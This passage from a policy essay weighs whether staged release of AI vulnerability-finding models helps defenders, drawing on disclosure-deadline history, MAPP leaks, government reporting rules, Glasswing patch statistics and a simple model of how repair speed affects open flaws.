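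Encryption also changed slowly, so once a strong foreign product existed, restricting American ones achieved little. With AI models, a new generation can reopen the gap between restricted models and those available elsewhere every few months. A restriction on Mythos Preview may have little effect by now, while one on GPT-6 Cyber still keeps some capability from attackers. To be useful, controls would have to be applied to each new generation and lifted from the old one, and the encryption rules were very slow to make that kind of change.

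## Whether a head start for defenders makes software safer

Staged release gives vetted defenders a head start by letting them use a capability before attackers have it. This makes software safer only if defenders fix flaws during that period and users install the fixes. Security researchers have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades, because anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell first and how long to keep it secret.

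### Why researchers set deadlines

In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually told the software's maker, or CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and waited for a fix. Many makers did little, because they lost no customers while a flaw stayed secret. Some researchers began publishing all the details at once, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq, a practice known as "full disclosure". This shamed makers into acting and let users switch off the affected feature, but attackers also read Bugtraq. In 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed published exploits for that year's destructive worms.

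Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after it is fixed or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, the software maker can delay a fix indefinitely while users remain exposed to a flaw they don't know about. In a 2010 study of patch releases, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that publishing a flaw made the maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

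CERT/CC adopted a 45-day disclosure deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. After complaints, it added a 14-day grace period for makers that were close to releasing a fix. Makers took about 80 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021, though the deadline may not explain all of that improvement.

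Project Zero has changed its rules several times since. The table shows when it would publish the details of a flaw that the maker fixes 80 days after the report:

| Rule in force | Details published |
|---|---|
| **2014 to 2019** | Usually day 80, with the fix |
| **2020** | Day 90 |
| **2021 to November 2026** | Day 110 |
| **From 13 November 2026** | Day 90 |
| **From 2 February 2027** | Day 60, before the fix |
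| **From 3 January 2028** | Day 30, before the fix |

The 2020 rule gave makers time to write thorough patches and customers time to install them, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. The 2021 rule added 30 days for installation. Willis (2025) described a delay that occurs before customers can install a patch, the "upstream patch gap", in which the original maker has a fix but companies that use its code in their own products have not yet shipped it. A phone can stay vulnerable for months after a chip company has repaired its driver. Project Zero therefore began to announce, within a week of reporting a flaw, which maker had received the report, without describing the flaw.

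Because of AI, Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw on a fixed day, whether or not a fix exists. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the team treats the delay as roughly zero, so withholding details after a patch protects almost nobody. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

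A company that still needed 52 days to fix a flaw would miss the 2028 deadline by three weeks, during which attackers could use the published details. Project Zero is counting on companies to fix flaws faster.

### When a vetted group hears first

Since 2008, Microsoft has given security companies something like a head start through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It tells them about flaws before it releases the patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Members usually hear a day ahead, and the most trusted ones up to five days ahead.

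Information has leaked even during these short head starts. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking details of a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. In 2021, according to press reports, Microsoft investigated whether members had leaked details of flaws in its Exchange email server, which hackers linked to China were exploiting before the patches came out.

The third case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Attackers began exploiting it on 7 July 2025, the day MAPP members received their last advance notice and a day before the first patches. They broke into more than 400 organisations. The timing suggests a leak, but Microsoft has not publicly confirmed one. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending demonstration exploits to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members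 now get a general description when the patch comes out.

Glasswing partners hold their advantage for months, which gives an insider much longer to misuse it. But the programme mainly shares a tool, which most partners use on their own code, so no partner receives a list of everyone else's unpatched flaws as MAPP members do. If a login leaks, Anthropic can switch it off. The lists of flaws that build up as the model works are harder to protect, because nobody can take back the information once it has been stolen.

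### Governments that want to know early

States also want to hear about flaws before the public does, partly to protect their own networks and partly to break into other people's.

US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws that government agencies find or buy. They weigh the benefit of telling the maker against the value of keeping the flaw for spying or police work. The process's 2017 public charter favours disclosure in most cases but allows exceptions, such as when an agency has promised a seller secrecy. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year and did not publish the number it kept.

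The NSA kept a Windows exploit called EternalBlue secret for about five years, until somebody stole it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers that were still unpatched, including many in British hospitals.

China requires makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule, in force since September 2021, also bars people from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it too. A 2023 Atlantic Council study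 found that the ministry shares its reports with bodies linked to Chinese intelligence, so early knowledge may help China's hackers as much as its defenders.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's narrower Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. More than 50 experts had objected to an early draft, partly because they feared a government database of unpatched flaws would attract spies. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a sensitive report.

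| | Flaws covered | Who hears | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US process** | Those that federal agencies find or buy | Officials, then the maker if they agree | No fixed date for telling the maker |
| **China's 2021 rule** | Those that makers of network products learn of | The industry ministry | 48 hours |
| **EU act** | Those that attackers already exploit | A national team and ENISA | 24 hours for a first warning |

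The EU's reporting rule carries the least risk for a flaw that only defenders know about, because it applies only after attackers have found the flaw. China's rule also covers flaws that attackers have not yet found, including those a Glasswing partner might discover.

Keeping software flaws secret makes more sense if nobody else is likely to find them. In 2017, the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of them in a year. Other researchers put the figure considerably higher. AI is probably raising it, which weakens the case for any government to keep the flaws it knows about secret.

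### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it looked like this:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Candidates found by Claude models** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers after review** | 1,862 |
| **Reported directly, without that review** | 3,225 |
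| **Patched by maintainers** | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, in 680 projects. Anthropic had reported less than a third of the flaws its reviewers had confirmed. It may have left some out because they were already known, but it admits that it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

Patching was already a bottleneck in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. Anthropic said at the time that such flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

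Companies that own their code seem to fix flaws faster. Customers who used the weaker Opus 4.7 to scan their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious. But outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own flaws without telling anyone (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The public figures may therefore make Glasswing look less successful than it is. Outsiders must also take the partners' results largely on trust, which *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls "a big problem".

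### VulnCheck's critique

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixed flaws from the programme in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He notes that the number rose by just 15 between early September and early November.

That count understates the progress because Garrity counted only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The company's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the same total at 421 in September, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months. That is still slow compared with the nearly 12,000 candidate flaws that Claude models added over the same period.

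Garrity's point about severity is more convincing. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. A volunteer who gets ten "urgent" reports, half of which can wait, may stop believing the label. The claim that 94.2% of findings are real also covers only the roughly one-sixth that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

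By early November, Garrity had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all flaws published in 2026. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which is the aim of a head start.

The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people, possibly including attackers, are evidently finding many of the same flaws. Defenders lose some of their head start every month that a confirmed flaw waits in Anthropic's queue.

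### More patches than people can handle

The increase in reported vulnerabilities extends well beyond Glasswing. More than 100,000 had entered public records by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

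Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The company credits language models for the volume. This is good evidence that a rich company can patch flaws that AI finds, but its customers still have to test and install all the patches.

Volunteers have a harder time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, spent hours checking Mythos Preview findings that turned out to include only one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has published, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because it can't handle so many confidential ones.

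Anthropic has responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans a project's code if its maintainers sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that people could check only about 6,000 of the first 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The scanner sends findings straight to maintainers, who must then do the checking instead of Anthropic. This suits projects with paid staff much better than those run by a few volunteers in their spare time. OpenAI has put $10 million in credits into a similar problem, and the first recipients include firms such as Trail of Bits that pair models with human experts. Paying for human time is probably more useful as long as maintainers are short of it.

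### How AI developers disclose what they find

Anthropic used to give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, like Project Zero. For reports made from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write fixes, and a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another.

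Under the new policy, a maker that is working on a fix can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power stations. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. Project Zero believes attackers can work out the details from the patch almost at once, but the wait may still slow down the less capable ones.

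In November, Anthropic admitted that it had missed its own deadline for publishing some serious flaws, which it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, so much of what the company's models find has no fixed publication date.

Outsiders can check some of this through the ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the record that reveals nothing about the flaw. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash, and a mismatch would show that the record had been altered. Outsiders still can't tell how many flaws the company never listed.

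By contrast, OpenAI's disclosure policy of June 2025 set no fixed deadline by default, so that the company could work with maintainers on a fix. This is easier on volunteers, but it removes the pressure that made deadlines useful.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also tried to speed up repairs by telling the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, check that they are real and decide which patches should come first. Glasswing slowed down at the checking and ranking steps, so the clearinghouse addresses a real problem.

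The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Its members include the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with open-source groups and infrastructure companies that officials did not name. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data.

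Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That could be valuable to a small water company facing hundreds of patches a month. But a shared list of serious unpatched flaws would be an even better target for attackers than a MAPP notice. The NSA, which helps shape the clearinghouse, can also use unpatched flaws for spying, so companies may want a promise that nobody will use their reports this way. The government does not seem to have published figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix.

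### Calculating what a head start is worth

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters so much. The numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose defenders know on the first day about every flaw that attackers will later be able to find, and that every four months they fix half of the remaining flaws and users install the fixes. The share still open at the end is:

0.5 ^ (length of head start ÷ time to close half)

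With a seven-month head start, Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, the result is 0.5 to the power 7/4, or about 30%. The table also uses the low and high ends of that estimate, three and 13 months:

| Time to close half the flaws | 3-month head start | 7-month head start | 13-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 35% open | 9% open | 1% open |
| **4 months** | 59% open | 30% open | 11% open |
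| **8 months** | 77% open | 55% open | 32% open |

Closing flaws twice as fast helps defenders as much as doubling their head start. Rival AI developers limit how far access controls can lengthen that head start, but they don't limit how fast software makers can patch. This is a strong argument for putting at least as much effort into helping maintainers as into restricting the model.

Delays at the beginning also leave more flaws open. If checking and reporting take the first two months, only five months remain for repair, and 42% of the flaws are still open at the end instead of 30%.

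Four months may be roughly right for ordinary companies. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Most flaws are less urgent than those, and the 55 days don't include the time needed to write the patch. Some devices never get an update. If a tenth of all devices never do and the rest follow the four-month pattern, the share still unpatched after seven months rises from 30% to 37%.

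Even a small share of open flaws can leave many organisations exposed, because an attacker may need only one way in. Suppose a company depends on ten programs, each with one serious flaw that has a 30% chance of still being open. If the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one flaw is open. If each flaw's chance of being open falls to 9%, the chance that at least one is open is still about 60%. The head start would make attacks harder to find and carry out, but it would not keep a determined attacker out of most companies.

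### Patches that teach attackers, and flaws that run out

The calculation also leaves out what attackers learn from each patch. Someone who installs updates the same day benefits from having many patches, but a hospital that updates twice a year may be worse off for a while, since attackers can exploit flaws they might not have found on their own. A head start is safer when updates install automatically, as they do in most web browsers, than when each customer has to schedule them.

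The value of a head start also depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out. In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla found little evidence that fixing flaws left noticeably fewer for attackers. Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that people were reporting fewer old flaws over time in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. If flaws are so plentiful that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, fixing a thousand of them does little good. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are encouraging because they suggest that different searchers often find the same flaws. But a stronger model will find flaws that today's models miss, and programmers add new ones every day, so defenders would need to repeat the work with each generation of models.

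Developers can also remove code that attackers could reach, or switch off features that few people need. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic had Claude look for such changes in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this kind of reduction "the one thing that reliably works". These changes can protect against undiscovered flaws, so their benefits can outlast the head start. But somebody usually depends on even the most obscure feature, so maintainers have to decide whether to remove it.
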